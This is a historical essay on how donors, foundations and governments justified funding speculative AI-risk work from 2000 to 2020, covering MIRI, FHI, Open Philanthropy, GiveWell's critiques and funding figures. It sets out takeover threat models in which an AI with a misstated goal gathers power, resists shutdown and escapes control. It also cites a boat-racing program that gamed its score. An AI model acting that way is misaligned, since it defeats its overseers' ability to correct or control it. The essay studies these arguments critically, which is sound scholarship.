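# How governments, foundations and think tanks justified funding work on speculative AI risk, 2000–2020

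## What it meant to fund work on AI risk before most experts took it seriously

Between 2000 and 2020, a few donors, universities, foundations, think tanks and governments funded or gave official attention to work on the possibility that future artificial intelligence (AI) could cause harm on a very large scale, above all by escaping human control. No AI system of those years could cause such harm, and most AI researchers thought the question premature. Speculative AI risk here means possible large-scale harm from systems that did not exist when the work was funded. Its extreme form is existential risk, which means human extinction or the permanent loss of humanity's long-term prospects.

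Two small institutes did most of the early work. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) began in 2000 as an American non-profit called the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence. The Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) opened at Oxford University in 2005. By 2020, university centres, safety teams inside AI companies and a large foundation had joined them. All of their backers had to justify funding research on a machine that nobody knew how to build.

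### The feared harm

In the basic argument, a machine that is neither evil nor conscious pursues a goal its makers did not intend, and is capable enough for the difference to matter. The mathematician Norbert Wiener (1960), in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, gave the example of a machine that plans a war by the rules of a war game. If the rules for victory leave out something the country cares about, the machine may win "a nominal victory on points" even as the country is destroyed. Wiener also recalled the sorcerer's apprentice, who orders a broom to fetch water and nearly drowns because it keeps carrying out the order.

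People can normally switch off a machine that misbehaves, so the worry becomes serious only if the machine can outwit them. *Timeline of AI safety* traces one way this could happen back to the British mathematician I. J. Good. In 1965 he described an "intelligence explosion", in which a machine better than people at designing machines could design an even better one, which could then do the same. Good thought the first such machine would be "the last invention that man need ever make", provided it was docile enough to tell people how to control it.

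The Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom, who founded FHI, gave the worry its best-known illustration in 2003. In *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, he imagined a superintelligence (an intellect that greatly exceeds human performance in almost every domain) whose only goal is to make paperclips, and which turns the Earth into paperclip factories. *The Superintelligent Will* (Bostrom, 2012) set out the two theses behind such examples. The orthogonality thesis holds that more or less any level of intelligence can go with more or less any final goal, so a more intelligent machine will not necessarily have better goals. The instrumental convergence thesis holds that very different final goals lead to similar sub-goals, such as acquiring resources and avoiding being switched off, because these help to achieve almost any goal. Together, the theses imply that a machine with a badly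 stated goal has reason to gather power and resist correction, even if nobody wanted it to. This argument is why alignment, the problem of making an AI system pursue what its designers or users intend, is important.

Each link is open to dispute. The orthogonality thesis establishes only that a brilliant machine could have a foolish goal, not that engineers are likely to build one. *What Is AI Safety?* (Harding and Kirk-Giannini, 2025) describes later versions of the argument, which add the premise that more capable systems will take longer sequences of actions towards distant goals without supervision. The argument needs this premise because a program that only sorts photographs, for example, has no use for resources. The evidence for misstated goals is better. In 2016 Jack Clark and Dario Amodei of OpenAI reported that a program trained to score points in a boat-racing game had circled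 a lagoon hitting the same targets instead of finishing the race. That failure is still far less serious than a machine taking over.

Campos and Schiff, in *The AI Extreme Risk Mitigation Philanthropic Sector*, a scholarly history of the field's donors, report that MIRI and FHI expected AI progress to accelerate sharply at some point, while the researchers and funders who gained influence from 2015 expected more gradual progress. If progress is gradual, engineers will meet small failures before large ones and can learn from them, but if it accelerates suddenly, they will have to rely on whatever theory exists at the time.

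### Why funders had reason to doubt it

People had been making large predictions about AI for decades. In his 1965 essay, Good wrote that an ultraintelligent machine would more likely than not be built before 2000. That same year Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI, predicted that within twenty years machines would do any work a man can do. In 1973 the mathematician James Lighthill told Britain's Science Research Council that the field had delivered far less than it had promised, and British support for it shrank. A grant officer in 2005 could therefore sensibly discount anyone who announced that powerful AI was coming, a rule of thumb that had worked for forty years. The wrong dates didn't refute the argument about goals, but they were relevant to whether to fund work on it then or in 2050.

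Funders also had no direct way to measure whether their grants reduced the risk. Campos and Schiff compare environmental donors, who can measure water quality or carbon emissions, with AI-risk donors, who must rely on indirect indicators. Those indicators depend on the donor's theory of the danger. Theorems count as progress for a donor who thinks alignment is a mathematical problem, but not for one who thinks it is an engineering problem. If no catastrophe happens, nobody can tell whether the grants contributed to that outcome.

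Funders who lack results to judge can usually look at credentials, but early funders of AI risk work had little of either. Campos and Schiff write that early donors chose people and teams without "established signals of credibility", in a subject that had no curriculum, university programmes or record of success. Critics added that only a minority at MIRI and FHI had a background in technical AI research. The lack of a recognised discipline matters because, as Harding and Kirk-Giannini explain, a discipline's boundaries influence which research people take seriously and whom they regard as an expert, especially once journals, departments and funding bodies have adopted those boundaries.

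Finally, AI risk was associated with science fiction and transhumanism. According to *Timeline of AI safety*, almost all discussion of it until 1950 was fiction, such as the 1920 play *R.U.R.*, which gave English the word "robot" and ends in human extinction. From 2000 to 2012 the field had close ties to transhumanism, a movement that welcomes a technologically transformed, "post-human" future. Bostrom's 2003 paper reappeared in 2009 in an anthology titled *Science Fiction and Philosophy*. Hostile critics used these associations against the field. *AI Risk Skepticism, A Comprehensive Survey* (2023) quotes one who dismissed AI safety proposals as "a non-solution to a non-problem" and accused their supporters of founding a new religion. The survey reasonably treats much of this criticism as attacks on character, but a reviewer who can fund only four of forty applications can reject one without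 refuting it.

AI risk was hard to fund because it was not yet a credible concern, meaning one that the reviewers, peers and voters a funder answers to will accept as a proper use of money. Credibility in this sense does not guarantee truth, and a true concern may lack it for decades. A research council needs the approval of scientists in established fields and a legislator has to face voters, but a rich individual giving away their own money answers to hardly anyone. This partly explains why the early money came from private donors such as the technology investors Peter Thiel and Jaan Tallinn. These donors still needed competent researchers who were willing to take their money.

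### Seven kinds of justification

Here, a "justification" means the reason an institution gave, in public or in its records, for spending money or staff time, though its motive may have been different. Seven kinds of justification recur, and most funders combined several.

The argument from *stakes* is that the possible loss is so large that even a small chance of preventing it is worth paying for. It relies on expected value, the sum of each possible outcome's value multiplied by its probability. For example, a one-in-a-million chance of saving seven billion people is worth 7,000 lives. Coefficient Giving's *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence* records that the American foundation, then called Open Philanthropy, reasoned similarly when it asked of any cause, "What's the highest imaginable impact here?" But nobody has measured the one-in-a-million probability,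 and if the loss is large enough, almost any invented probability would justify the spending. Sadoff's *Artificial Intelligence as an Effective Altruism Cause Area* objects on moral grounds that such reasoning puts a hypothetical disaster ahead of ongoing and solvable ones.

The argument from neglect is that so few people work on a problem that an extra dollar or researcher makes a large difference. In *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Holden Karnofsky gave "high neglectedness" as one of three grounds for making AI a priority of Open Philanthropy in 2016. But low spending may mean either that others have overlooked a problem or that they have considered it and decided it is not worth working on, as with perpetual motion.

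Funders without expertise of their own often rely on *expert endorsement*, the fact that people with recognised standing take the problem seriously. Robert Wiblin of the career-advice organisation 80,000 Hours cited Stuart Russell, author of the best-selling AI textbook, and the physicist Stephen Hawking. Russell's endorsement is stronger evidence because Hawking's standing was in physics, not AI. Neither endorsement shows how many other experts would have declined to give one.

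A funder could justify the work by its usefulness today, without having to forecast advanced AI. On this argument, the work improves present AI systems, so it is worthwhile even if the feared future never comes. A funder could cite the 2016 paper *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, which addressed harmful behaviour arising from the poor design of real systems. A sceptic could reply that companies already have every reason to fix their own products, and that the fixes may not work on a machine that can outwit its makers.

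The *preparation* argument was that people and institutions take years to build and must exist before the problem becomes urgent. Coefficient Giving's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) still uses this argument, defending faster giving on the grounds that "organizations need calendar time to expand, hire, and make plans". Twenty years earlier, the natural objection was that nobody knew what to prepare for, so early funding might train people to work on the wrong kind of AI.

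*National competition* appeals to governments as a justification because a state may feel it must understand advanced AI if its rivals are developing it. In 1966 Cecil Maxwell, in a book quoted in *Timeline of AI safety*, predicted that nations would hand decisions to "mechanical ministers" for fear of domination by others that had already done so. Funding work for this reason may intensify the competition, since every state that hurries gives its rivals a reason to hurry too.

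*Public reassurance* differs from the other justifications because the funder need not believe in the danger. The purpose of examining the worry is to answer public fear, as when a scientific society convenes a panel after a run of newspaper stories about robot takeovers. People may suspect that the organisers of such an inquiry chose its conclusion in advance.

Some of these justifications are hard to reconcile. Each eminent person who signs a statement of support strengthens the argument that the work is well endorsed but weakens the argument that it is neglected. A funder who promises useful results now has partly conceded that the distant danger is not reason enough to fund the work.

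### How much money

There are no official statistics on this funding. The usual starting point is the Centre for Effective Altruism's *Changes in funding in the AI safety field* (2017), by Seb Farquhar. For 2019, the standard source is 80,000 Hours' *How are resources in effective altruism allocated across issues?* (2021). Both organisations belong to effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out where time and money do the most good. The last row of the table gives a recent figure from Coefficient Giving for comparison.

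| Year | Amount | Source | What the figure covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2014 | $1.75 million | Centre for Effective Altruism | Spending at FHI and MIRI |
| 2017 | about $9–10.5 million (forecast) | Centre for Effective Altruism | Groups working explicitly on existential risk from AI, including company researchers |
| 2019 | about $40 million | 80,000 Hours | Giving by donors in effective altruism, largely a 2017–2019 average |
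| 2025 | $351 million | Coefficient Giving | One funder's commitments to technical safety, security and field-building |

The growth is real, but the rows measure different things. Farquhar tried to count money when researchers spent it, and included staff at companies such as Google DeepMind at a guessed $300,000 each. By this method, when a lightly funded researcher leaves a non-profit for OpenAI, their counted cost rises about tenfold, and the field's total rises too, even if they do no more work. The 2017 figure was "a very loose guess" made early that year. Later summaries often give it as $9 million, while the Centre's page has $10.5 million.

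80,000 Hours counted grants instead, left out donors outside effective altruism, and called the results "extremely rough". It averaged Open Philanthropy's giving over three years because large grants made the yearly totals uneven. Open Philanthropy gave $30 million to OpenAI in 2017 and $55 million to the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a Washington think tank, in 2019. If both grants were counted in full in the AI category, they account for about $28 million of the $40 million after averaging.

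Recent totals are uncertain too. Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026) credits Coefficient Giving with $409 million for 2025, not $351 million, apparently by adding two of its funds. The bulletin also warns that some money may be counted twice, once under the original donor and once under an intermediary. Still, Coefficient Giving now commits nearly nine times as much in a year as 80,000 Hours found for the whole field in 2019, and it expects to pass $1 billion in 2026.

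The argument that AI safety was neglected depends partly on how the field is defined. Harding and Kirk-Giannini want "AI safety" to cover all work against harm from AI, including bias and loss of privacy. By that definition, the field was never as small as the table suggests. Farquhar left out near-term policy and mainstream computer science on checking and controlling software, partly because its relevance was hard to judge. That choice is reasonable, but a narrow definition produces the low total that the argument requires, and the people who chose the definition mostly accepted the argument.

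By any definition, spending on AI safety was tiny compared with investment in AI itself. Farquhar estimated the 2016 total at $6.56 million across more than fifty organisations. According to provisional data from the research group AI Impacts, equity deals with AI start-ups that year totalled about $5 billion, some 760 times as much.

### What the evidence can bear

The sources for this history are grant pages, official reports, budgets and the recollections of people who took part. Grant pages and reports are especially useful because they date from close to the decision, but they were written with an audience in mind. They are good evidence of what an institution thought it could defend in public, but weaker evidence of why it acted. Budgets and tax filings are harder to slant, but they usually include no reasons for the spending.

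Recollections are the closest evidence of motive, but they need the most care because they can get even simple facts wrong. Campos and Schiff date the founding of FHI to 2003 and Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* to 2013; the correct years are 2005 and 2014. They also say MIRI turned to the dangers of AI in 2005, but according to *Timeline of AI safety*, its tax forms gave its mission as creating a "Friendly, self-improving Artificial Intelligence" until 2006. Both may be right, since an organisation may update its paperwork some time after its aims change, but a historian with only the later recollection would not know about the discrepancy.

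Hindsight can also make early funders look wiser than they were. In 2026 Coefficient Giving praised long-serving staff for "prescient" work begun well before the rest of the world caught up. The work may have been prescient, but people whose bets failed seldom get to write the history, and a grant that one of its makers considered a long shot in 2015 can look like foresight ten years later.

Matching recollections from several participants are not independent evidence. In *Field-building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*, Ahmed and colleagues (2024) describe overlapping groups that have merged into one community, with its own web forums, career advice, forecasts and prizes. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) draws on their study to warn about heavy reliance on trust and reputation. Participants who have read and debated the same posts for fifteen years may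 remember the same reason for a grant because it was the actual reason, or because the community later came to accept that explanation. A document from the time deserves more weight than these recollections where they conflict.

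## The Singularity Institute and the argument from enormous stakes, 2000–2012

The Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence originally set out to build the kind of machine it later warned about. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught American writer on AI, founded it in 2000 with funding from the internet entrepreneurs Brian and Sabine Atkins. The "Singularity" in its name is the point at which machines become more intelligent than people and change starts to become too fast for people to understand. When the institute gained charitable status in April 2001, Yudkowsky (2001) announced that its long-term purpose was to "directly implement the Singularity" by designing and teaching a "seed" AI, a program that can understand and improve itself. The institute was also studying how to make such a program "Friendly" by giving it benevolent goals.

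Yudkowsky at first expected a sufficiently intelligent machine to work out good values for itself. Once he gave up that belief, he expected an AI built without special care to be catastrophic, and in about 2005 preventing such a catastrophe became the institute's main task. But he never dropped his plan to build an AI. In a 2011 comment under *Safety Culture and the Marginal Effect of a Dollar*, a post on the institute's web forum LessWrong, he described his aim as assembling a team to solve the basic problems of Friendly AI "and then afterward build FAI". So donors who gave money to prevent a dangerous AI were also supporting people who hoped to build a powerful one first.

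### A few donors and a conference

For its first five years the institute had very little money. *SIAI* (2011), an outsider's review of its tax filings, puts its balance at the end of 2004 at about $32,450. From 2002 to 2005 the institute paid Yudkowsky through research grants instead of a salary. Income rose from 2006, when larger donors began giving. In 2007 three people gave about $323,000 between them: Peter Thiel ($125,000), Robert F. Zahra Jr ($123,000) and Brian Cartmell ($75,000). By 2009 the annual budget was $541,080.

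ProPublica's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute Inc*, which reproduces figures from the institute's tax filings, has yearly totals from 2010 onwards.

| Year | Total revenue | Contributions | Programme income | Expenses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 | $914,898 | $756,002 | $158,891 | $644,669 |
| 2011 | $946,356 | $664,211 | $282,134 | $955,744 |
| 2012 | $1,633,946 | $1,006,055 | $295,086 | $1,314,099 |
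| 2013 | $1,722,383 | $1,329,419 | $1,203 | $702,093 |

The totals for 2012 and 2013 also include $332,324 and $365,806 from sales of assets.

The programme income came from the Singularity Summit, a conference on AI and other emerging technologies that the institute started at Stanford in 2006 with Thiel and the inventor Ray Kurzweil. *SIAI* dates the first entrance fee to 2008, but *The Singularity Summit 2007, September 8th-9th, San Francisco, CA* (Emerson, 2007) was already offering tickets for $50. The Summit brought in up to 30% of the institute's revenue but cost nearly as much to run. It was more useful for getting press coverage and meeting possible donors.

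Singularity Institute staff told GiveWell, an American organisation that evaluates charities for donors, that they had raised $500,000 to $700,000 over the previous year, including $250,000 from Thiel (GiveWell 2011). The 2010 filing shows a higher total, perhaps because it covers a different twelve months. On either figure, Thiel supplied between a quarter and a half of the income. Yudkowsky earned about $80,000 a year and the president, Michael Vassar, $60,000.

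It isn't clear that Thiel, the institute's largest donor, accepted its reasoning. Karnofsky, who co-founded GiveWell and later ran Open Philanthropy, looked for a public statement in which Thiel endorsed the institute's specific views and found none. He thought Thiel might be giving because of the Summit, or because he generally liked ambitious technology.

### From astronomical waste to eight lives per dollar

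The institute's supporters had an argument that made its small size almost irrelevant. It starts with Bostrom's *Astronomical Waste* (2003), which is about what is lost by delaying space settlement. If, as utilitarians believe, the world is better the more happy lives it contains, and people could one day settle other stars, then delay is a loss because fewer of those lives will exist. Bostrom calculated that the local supercluster of galaxies could hold so many people that each second of delay in settling it loses over ten trillion potential lives.

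Bostrom concluded that utilitarians should put safety far ahead of speed, even though his argument seems to favour developing technology as fast as possible. Galaxies last for billions of years, so a delay of a few decades loses only a minute fraction of the possible future, while extinction loses all of it. One per cent of a billion years is ten million years, so a utilitarian should accept a delay of that length to cut the risk of extinction by one percentage point. By the same reasoning, reducing existential risk should come ahead of nearly everything else.

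The argument depends on counting people who may never exist as heavily as people alive now, an assumption many philosophers reject. Bostrom granted that someone who cares only about existing people also has reason to care about speed, because those people will die while they wait.

Anna Salamon, a researcher at the institute, connected existential risk with AI in *Shaping the intelligence explosion*, the opening talk of the 2009 Summit. She made four claims: intelligence can transform the world, an intelligence explosion may be sudden, an uncontrolled one would kill everyone, and a controlled one could save us. She supported the third claim by arguing that a powerful AI would rearrange its surroundings to suit its goals, and that most rearrangements of people and their environment are fatal to people. None of the four claims includes a probability or shows that a donation would change that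 probability.

In her closing talk at the same Summit, Salamon put the risk from AI at 7% and the number of lives affected at about 7 billion, an expected loss of 490 million lives, as the sceptical reporter for The New Atlantis (2009) noted. She then estimated how much a given amount of work might reduce the risk, and concluded that every $100 would save roughly 800 lives. When a LessWrong reader asked whether to give $1,000 to the institute or to a foundation for research on ageing, she "very crudely" put the institute's value at eight expected lives per dollar. Both figures covered only people already alive. She mentioned future generations as a much larger bonus, but her case didn't depend on the trillions of future lives in Bostrom's argument.

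The estimate of eight lives saved per dollar rested on a remarkable assumption about how much a dollar could reduce the risk of human extinction. Eight lives out of 7 billion is a little over one part in a billion, so each dollar had to lower the probability of extinction by about that much. If every dollar had the same effect, $61 million would have removed the entire 7% risk. A defender could plausibly reply that the first dollars given to a neglected problem achieve more than later ones, but nobody had measured what the first dollars achieved.

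Salamon told her audience not to trust the calculation too much, but she also said that the bargain seemed robust and that a more gradual arrival of advanced AI might lower the figure by only a factor of ten. In 2013 she withdrew that assurance, saying that her estimate had fallen, though it was still high, and that she would no longer call any particular calculation robust. Defenders also objected that critics had turned an estimate about AI risk work in general into a claim about the institute. That objection may be fair for the talk, but her answer to the donor was about the institute.

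### One estimate worked through

*Safety Culture and the Marginal Effect of a Dollar* shows in more detail how people in this circle produced such figures. It grew out of an evening's discussion at a "rationality minicamp" in 2011. In its model, one researcher, drawn at random from the whole field, has the insight that makes advanced AI possible, and humanity survives only if this researcher takes safety seriously. Donors can improve the odds by funding good safety papers, which persuade some of the researchers who do not yet take safety seriously.

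The model has three inputs. The risk of catastrophe from AI, A, is 10%. The share of researchers whom 100 good papers would win over, R, is 30%. The cost of one paper, C, is $100,000, roughly the full cost of a graduate student for a year. The reduction in risk per dollar is then

A × R / (100 × C) = 0.1 × 0.3 / 10,000,000 = 3 × 10⁻⁹,

or three in a billion. Multiplied by 7 billion people, this comes to 21 lives per dollar. The post gives "a little over two", so its author slipped by a factor of ten in the final multiplication. The total confirms this: $10 million buys a cut of three percentage points in the risk, three per cent of 7 billion is 210 million lives, and 210 million divided by 10 million is 21.

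The author was suspicious of so large a number, but thought the work would remain an extraordinarily good deal unless the estimate was cut by a further factor of at least a thousand, and could find no reason to cut it that much. Commenters suggested several. Yudkowsky pointed out that a researcher who is worried about AI does not necessarily know how to build a safe one. Persuasion might at most make that person stop, and the next researcher in line would then destroy the world a little later. Another commenter noted that commercial or military competition favours reckless projects, so the random draw makes the outlook too optimistic.

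A reader called GuySrinivasan tried to put numbers on these doubts. He divided the value by ten because persuading the first researcher doesn't produce a friendly AI first, and by another thirty because most converts would not be careful in the right way. Applied to the correct figure of 21 lives per dollar, this leaves 0.07, or one life for about $14, still far cheaper than any charity GiveWell recommended. But another reader asked why anyone should accept a 10% risk instead of, say, 0.000001%. With that input the original formula gives one life for about $480,000, and the money would do more good building wells in Africa. The whole conclusion depended on this input, and the readers had no evidence that could settle a ten-million-fold disagreement about it.

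One commenter stressed that a couple of participants had drafted the model and that the institute did not advocate it. In the commenter's own rough calculations, persuasion counted for much less. This is a fair defence of the institute, but only for this model, because Salamon worked there and her estimate of eight lives per dollar was of the same order.

### Pascal's mugging

Yudkowsky had named the best-known objection to this way of reasoning. In a 2007 blog post he imagined a stranger who demands five dollars and threatens to use magic powers to kill an unimaginably large number of people unless he gets it. The stranger is almost certainly lying, but he can keep raising the number until even a minute probability multiplied by it outweighs five dollars. Someone who always maximises expected value has to pay him, and anyone else who makes the same threat. Yudkowsky called this "Pascal's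 mugging", after Blaise Pascal's wager that an infinite reward makes belief in God a good bet even if God is unlikely to exist. Bostrom published his own version in a philosophy journal in 2009. Nearly everyone agrees that paying is absurd, but there is no agreement on which step in the reasoning is wrong.

Karnofsky and Nick Beckstead, a philosopher who later worked for Open Philanthropy, argued in the comments under GiveWell's *Singularity Summit* (2010) about whether donating to the institute was a case of Pascal's mugging. Beckstead compared giving with voting. In some American swing states, a single vote has about a one-in-ten-million chance of deciding a presidential election, yet nobody thinks voters there are being mugged. Cutting existential risk by one percentage point would be worth 70 million expected lives, which he thought more important than a good election result, so a one-in-ten-million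 chance of achieving such a cut should not count as a mugging either. That chance is equivalent to lowering the risk by one in a billion, and he found it plausible that a lifetime of effective donations could do that much.

Beckstead offered this as a threshold rather than a best guess. Still, for Salamon's estimate to hold, a single dollar had to achieve as much as Beckstead claimed for a lifetime of giving.

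Karnofsky replied that he did not object to low probabilities in themselves. He would pay to avert a one-in-a-billion chance of a billion deaths if he had high confidence in the figures. He used "mugging" to mean a case where he had no sense of the probability except that it seemed very low, and felt pushed to invest only because he could not conceive of a number small enough to justify refusing. Beckstead answered that someone can be unsure of a probability but sure that it exceeds some minimum. For example, nobody knows how the copper market will be doing in thirty years, but the chance that it will be doing very well is surely above one in a thousand. But Karnofsky would not set even a minimum for the institute's chance of success.

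Their real disagreement was about evidence more than about the ethics of small chances. Karnofsky also complained that most arguments for giving to existential-risk charities would sound equally good whatever the facts about the world, the proposal or the staff. This is a strong point against the stakes argument as a guide for donors. If enormous stakes are enough to justify a grant, they justify one to any organisation that cites them, so a donor can't use them to choose between a good organisation and a bad one.

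### The Bayesian reply

In August 2011 Karnofsky formalized this discomfort in a GiveWell post, *Why We Can't Take Expected Value Estimates Literally (Even When They're Unbiased)*. He argued that donors should treat an estimate of a charity's value as evidence and combine it with what they already believe about charities in general. They could do this with Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising beliefs in light of evidence.

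In the simplest case, the donor's prior belief is a bell curve with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. This means that a typical project does no better than the alternative, and that very large effects are very rare. The donor then meets an estimate, X, which also has a bell-shaped error. The adjusted value is an average of the prior mean and the estimate, with each weighted by one over its variance (the square of its standard deviation). If the error is as large as the estimate itself, the estimate gets a weight of 1/X² while the prior gets a weight of 1. The adjusted value is then

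(0 × 1 + X × 1/X²) / (1 + 1/X²) = X / (X² + 1).

A claim of 1 shrinks to 0.5, and a claim of 10 shrinks to 10/101, or about 0.1. Above 1, the more a charity claims, the less a donor should expect from it. This happens because, when the error always equals the estimate, a claim of 1,000 is no better supported than a claim of 1, since each is one standard error from zero. The larger claim is also much less consistent with what the donor already knew.

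The result depends on how quickly the error grows, as the following table shows.

| Claimed value (X) | Adjusted, if the error equals X | Adjusted, if the error is the square root of X | Adjusted, if the error stays at 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 10 | 0.10 | 0.91 | 5 |
| 100 | 0.01 | 0.99 | 50 |
| 1,000 | 0.001 | 0.999 | 500 |

The reply therefore fails when a large claim rests on reasonably good measurement. If the error grows no faster than the square root of the estimate, a larger claim is never worth less than a smaller one. If the error stays fixed, a claim is worth half its estimated value.

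It also fails if the bell curve is the wrong prior. On this curve the chance that a given project is worth 10 or more is below one in 10²², so a donor who took it literally could hardly believe that eradicating smallpox saved tens of millions of lives for about $300 million. If the true distribution has a longer tail, with a few projects vastly better than the rest, the donor should discount large claims much less, and with a long enough tail the projects with the largest claims can again rank highest. Finally, the donor has to choose which projects to base the prior on, and a prior based on ordinary charities may be a poor guide to the few groups that try to prevent extinction.

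Karnofsky's reply works well, however, against the lives-per-dollar estimates. Informed readers could differ ten-million-fold over one input, so the errors were at least as large as the estimates themselves. He explained why a donor could accept all of the argument's arithmetic and still decline to donate, though he did not show that the institute's work was worthless.

### Karnofsky's critique of May 2012

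GiveWell's readers kept asking about the institute, and in May 2012 Karnofsky published a long assessment on LessWrong, where the institute's supporters would see it. He recommended against donating. This time he began with the institute's own theory and left the general problem of small probabilities until near the end.

Karnofsky's first objection was that a "Friendly" AI would be extraordinarily dangerous. He put the chance of disaster above 90% if the institute switched its machine on, even if it had a formal argument that the machine was safe and a hundred of the world's most intelligent and experienced people had checked that argument. He quoted a LessWrong commenter, Wei Dai, who had pointed out that after decades of practice, cryptographers still publish security proofs that turn out to be wrong or to rest on a wrong definition of security. By the institute's own account, a small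 mistake would be fatal, and its plan did not allow for experiments beforehand.

Karnofsky's second objection was that the institute had overlooked a safer design, which he called a tool. Google Maps, for example, scores possible routes and displays the best one, and the user decides whether to follow it. An agent would calculate the best action and carry it out. Almost all existing software worked as a tool, or could easily do so, and a tool has no motive to deceive its user. A very capable tool might even help researchers solve the problem of Friendly AI. He argued that by concentrating on agents, the institute was promoting the more dangerous approach.

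He also thought that the institute's scenario required too many specific things to happen together. Other advances might change the world so much before general AI arrived that present theory would be useless, and he compared some of the work to designing Facebook before the internet existed. He put the chance at over 90% that the distinction between "Friendly" and "Unfriendly" goals would prove irrelevant or unimportant. He concluded that the institute would most likely have no effect on the risk of extinction, and that if it had one, it would increase the risk.

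Karnofsky was as unimpressed by the organisation as by its theory. It had few publications and no impressive endorsements of its specific views. Its staff seemed to spend most of their time on forum posts, rationality training and other work with little connection to AI. They appeared to believe that they were unusually rational, but had no achievements to show it. In 2009 someone had stolen $118,803 from the institute, 22% of that year's budget, and Karnofsky saw the theft as a major failure of hiring or financial controls.

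Supporters had told Karnofsky that "even an infinitesimal chance that it is right" would be enough to justify support, given the stakes. He called this a form of Pascal's mugging and referred readers to his earlier posts. He also argued that being the only organisation working on a cause is not a good reason for it to receive support. Donors who cared about existential risk, he suggested, could put money aside in a dedicated fund until a better organisation appeared. He considered the cause itself fairly promising and planned to investigate it. This was the first sign of a change of mind that would later bring the field much of its money.

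### The institute's replies

Luke Muehlhauser, the institute's executive director since late 2011, had read a draft and agreed that Karnofsky's complaints were either correct, especially about past organisational competence, or incorrect but not yet answered in clear writing. He added that if someone started a more effective and equally flexible organisation, the institute should probably close and try to move its supporters there. Carl Shulman, who wrote papers for the institute, had already acknowledged in the 2011 discussion of *Safety Culture* that it had badly underestimated how hard it would be to get skilled people to finish the papers it had promised donors in 2010.

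Yudkowsky hardly disagreed with Karnofsky about the dangers of a Friendly AI. He wrote that the problem was extremely hard, but that not trying would be worse because somebody would then build an unfriendly one. That answer works only if there is no safer alternative, so it depended on whether Karnofsky's proposed "tool", a program that only recommends plans, would be safer. Yudkowsky replied that a tool would need the same experts, and compared Karnofsky's view to supposing that someone who optimises sales for an orange company could not do it for a banana company. A tool still has to model the world, identify the user within it and rank plans by some measure of what people want, and an error in any of these can put a disastrous plan at the top of the list.

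Yudkowsky's reply gives reason to doubt that tools are safe, but not that they are safer than agents. A driver can see when Google Maps has suggested a route through a lake. People lose that protection when a plan is too long or too strange for them to check, and those are the plans for which they would most want a superintelligent adviser. Karnofsky's stronger criticism was that the institute had assumed AI would be an agent and had published almost nothing to defend that assumption.

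Karnofsky and the institute agreed that enormous stakes did not justify funding on an infinitesimal chance. Karnofsky reported that Vassar and Yudkowsky rejected that argument, and that prominent people at the institute wanted support only from those who thought it a strong organisation with strong arguments. Muehlhauser, too, argued that an AI catastrophe was plausible within the century, not just barely possible, so the popular image of the institute as a Pascal's mugger is wrong in this respect.

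But the stakes argument involves two probabilities, and this answer deals with only one of them. Salamon's 7% chance of catastrophe is high enough that a person can reasonably worry about it. The chance that a particular donation prevents the catastrophe is tiny by anyone's estimate, and it was the number for which the institute had the least evidence. Beckstead's comparison with voting helps here only if the donor has some idea of how a donation affects the outcome.

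Karnofsky and the institute also continued to disagree about how much the far future matters. In a January 2014 conversation with Yudkowsky and Muehlhauser, which Open Philanthropy (2014) published, Karnofsky said he was interested in global catastrophic risks and did not think a very sharp distinction between these and existential risks was very important. Bostrom's argument depends on that distinction, because it treats a disaster that humanity survives as a negligible loss compared with one that ends humanity's future.

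### A new name and a turn to mathematics

Contributions to the institute rose despite Karnofsky's criticism, from $664,211 in 2011 to just over $1 million in 2012 and $1.33 million in 2013. They might have risen faster without it, but the institute's existing donors evidently did not rely on GiveWell's judgment.

In 2012 the Singularity Institute moved its rationality training into a separate organisation, the Center for Applied Rationality, and at the end of the year it sold the Summit to Singularity University, a Californian education company. Its programme income fell from $295,086 to $1,203. It changed its name to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in February 2013, according to MIRI's *Transparency and Financials*.

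Under its new name, the institute concentrated on mathematical research and held workshops on problems such as how a program could trust a successor that reasons as powerfully as it does. This partly answered Karnofsky's complaint that the institute avoided outside tests, since mathematicians with no concern about AI could check its proofs, but it did not address his objection that the theory might be irrelevant to the machines people eventually built.

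## The 2003 US nanotechnology law that mentioned AI beyond human capacity

The U.S. Congress's *21st Century Nanotechnology Research and Development Act* (Public Law 108-153), enacted in December 2003, authorised five agencies to spend about $3.68 billion over four years on nanotechnology, the engineering of materials and devices at the scale of atoms and molecules. It also required them to consider the social effects of the research, including the possible use of nanotechnology in "developing artificial intelligence which exceeds human capacity".

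That was thirteen years before the White House's 2016 reports on AI. The clause originated with one congressman, Brad Sherman, a California Democrat.

### What the clause required

The clause appears in a list of eleven activities for a national nanotechnology programme. One activity was to consider "ethical, legal, environmental, and other appropriate societal concerns" as the technology developed, and Congress gave only two examples of such concerns, superhuman AI and the enhancement of human intelligence. Agencies had to set up research to identify societal concerns, require the new nanotechnology centres to do some of this work, combine it with laboratory research as far as possible, and hold public discussions.

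A separate section ordered a one-time study by the National Research Council, which advises the government on science. The council had to assess whether the responsible development of nanotechnology needed standards, guidelines or strategies. The section listed six topics for the study, starting with self-replicating machines and ending with AI.

These duties were weak because nobody had to show that an AI system would be safe, and no official gained the power to stop a project. An agency could spend its whole societal budget on toxic particles and still argue that it had complied. The clause also covered only AI that nanotechnology helped to create, so it probably did not apply to a dangerous program on an ordinary computer. The law's definition of nanotechnology required "fundamentally new molecular organization", although some other definitions already included ordinary computer chips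 because their parts were so small.

### A hearing about public trust

Two popular works had linked nanotechnology with intelligent machines. In a 2000 article for the magazine *Wired*, Bill Joy, chief scientist at Sun Microsystems, warned that robotics, genetic engineering and nanotechnology could make humans an endangered species. Michael Crichton's novel *Prey* (2002) is about swarms of tiny, intelligent robots that reproduce and kill. The House Committee on Science's *The Societal Implications of Nanotechnology* (2003) includes the briefing paper for a congressional hearing on 9 April 2003, which cited both works and said that many experts had dismissed Joy's predictions as science fiction.

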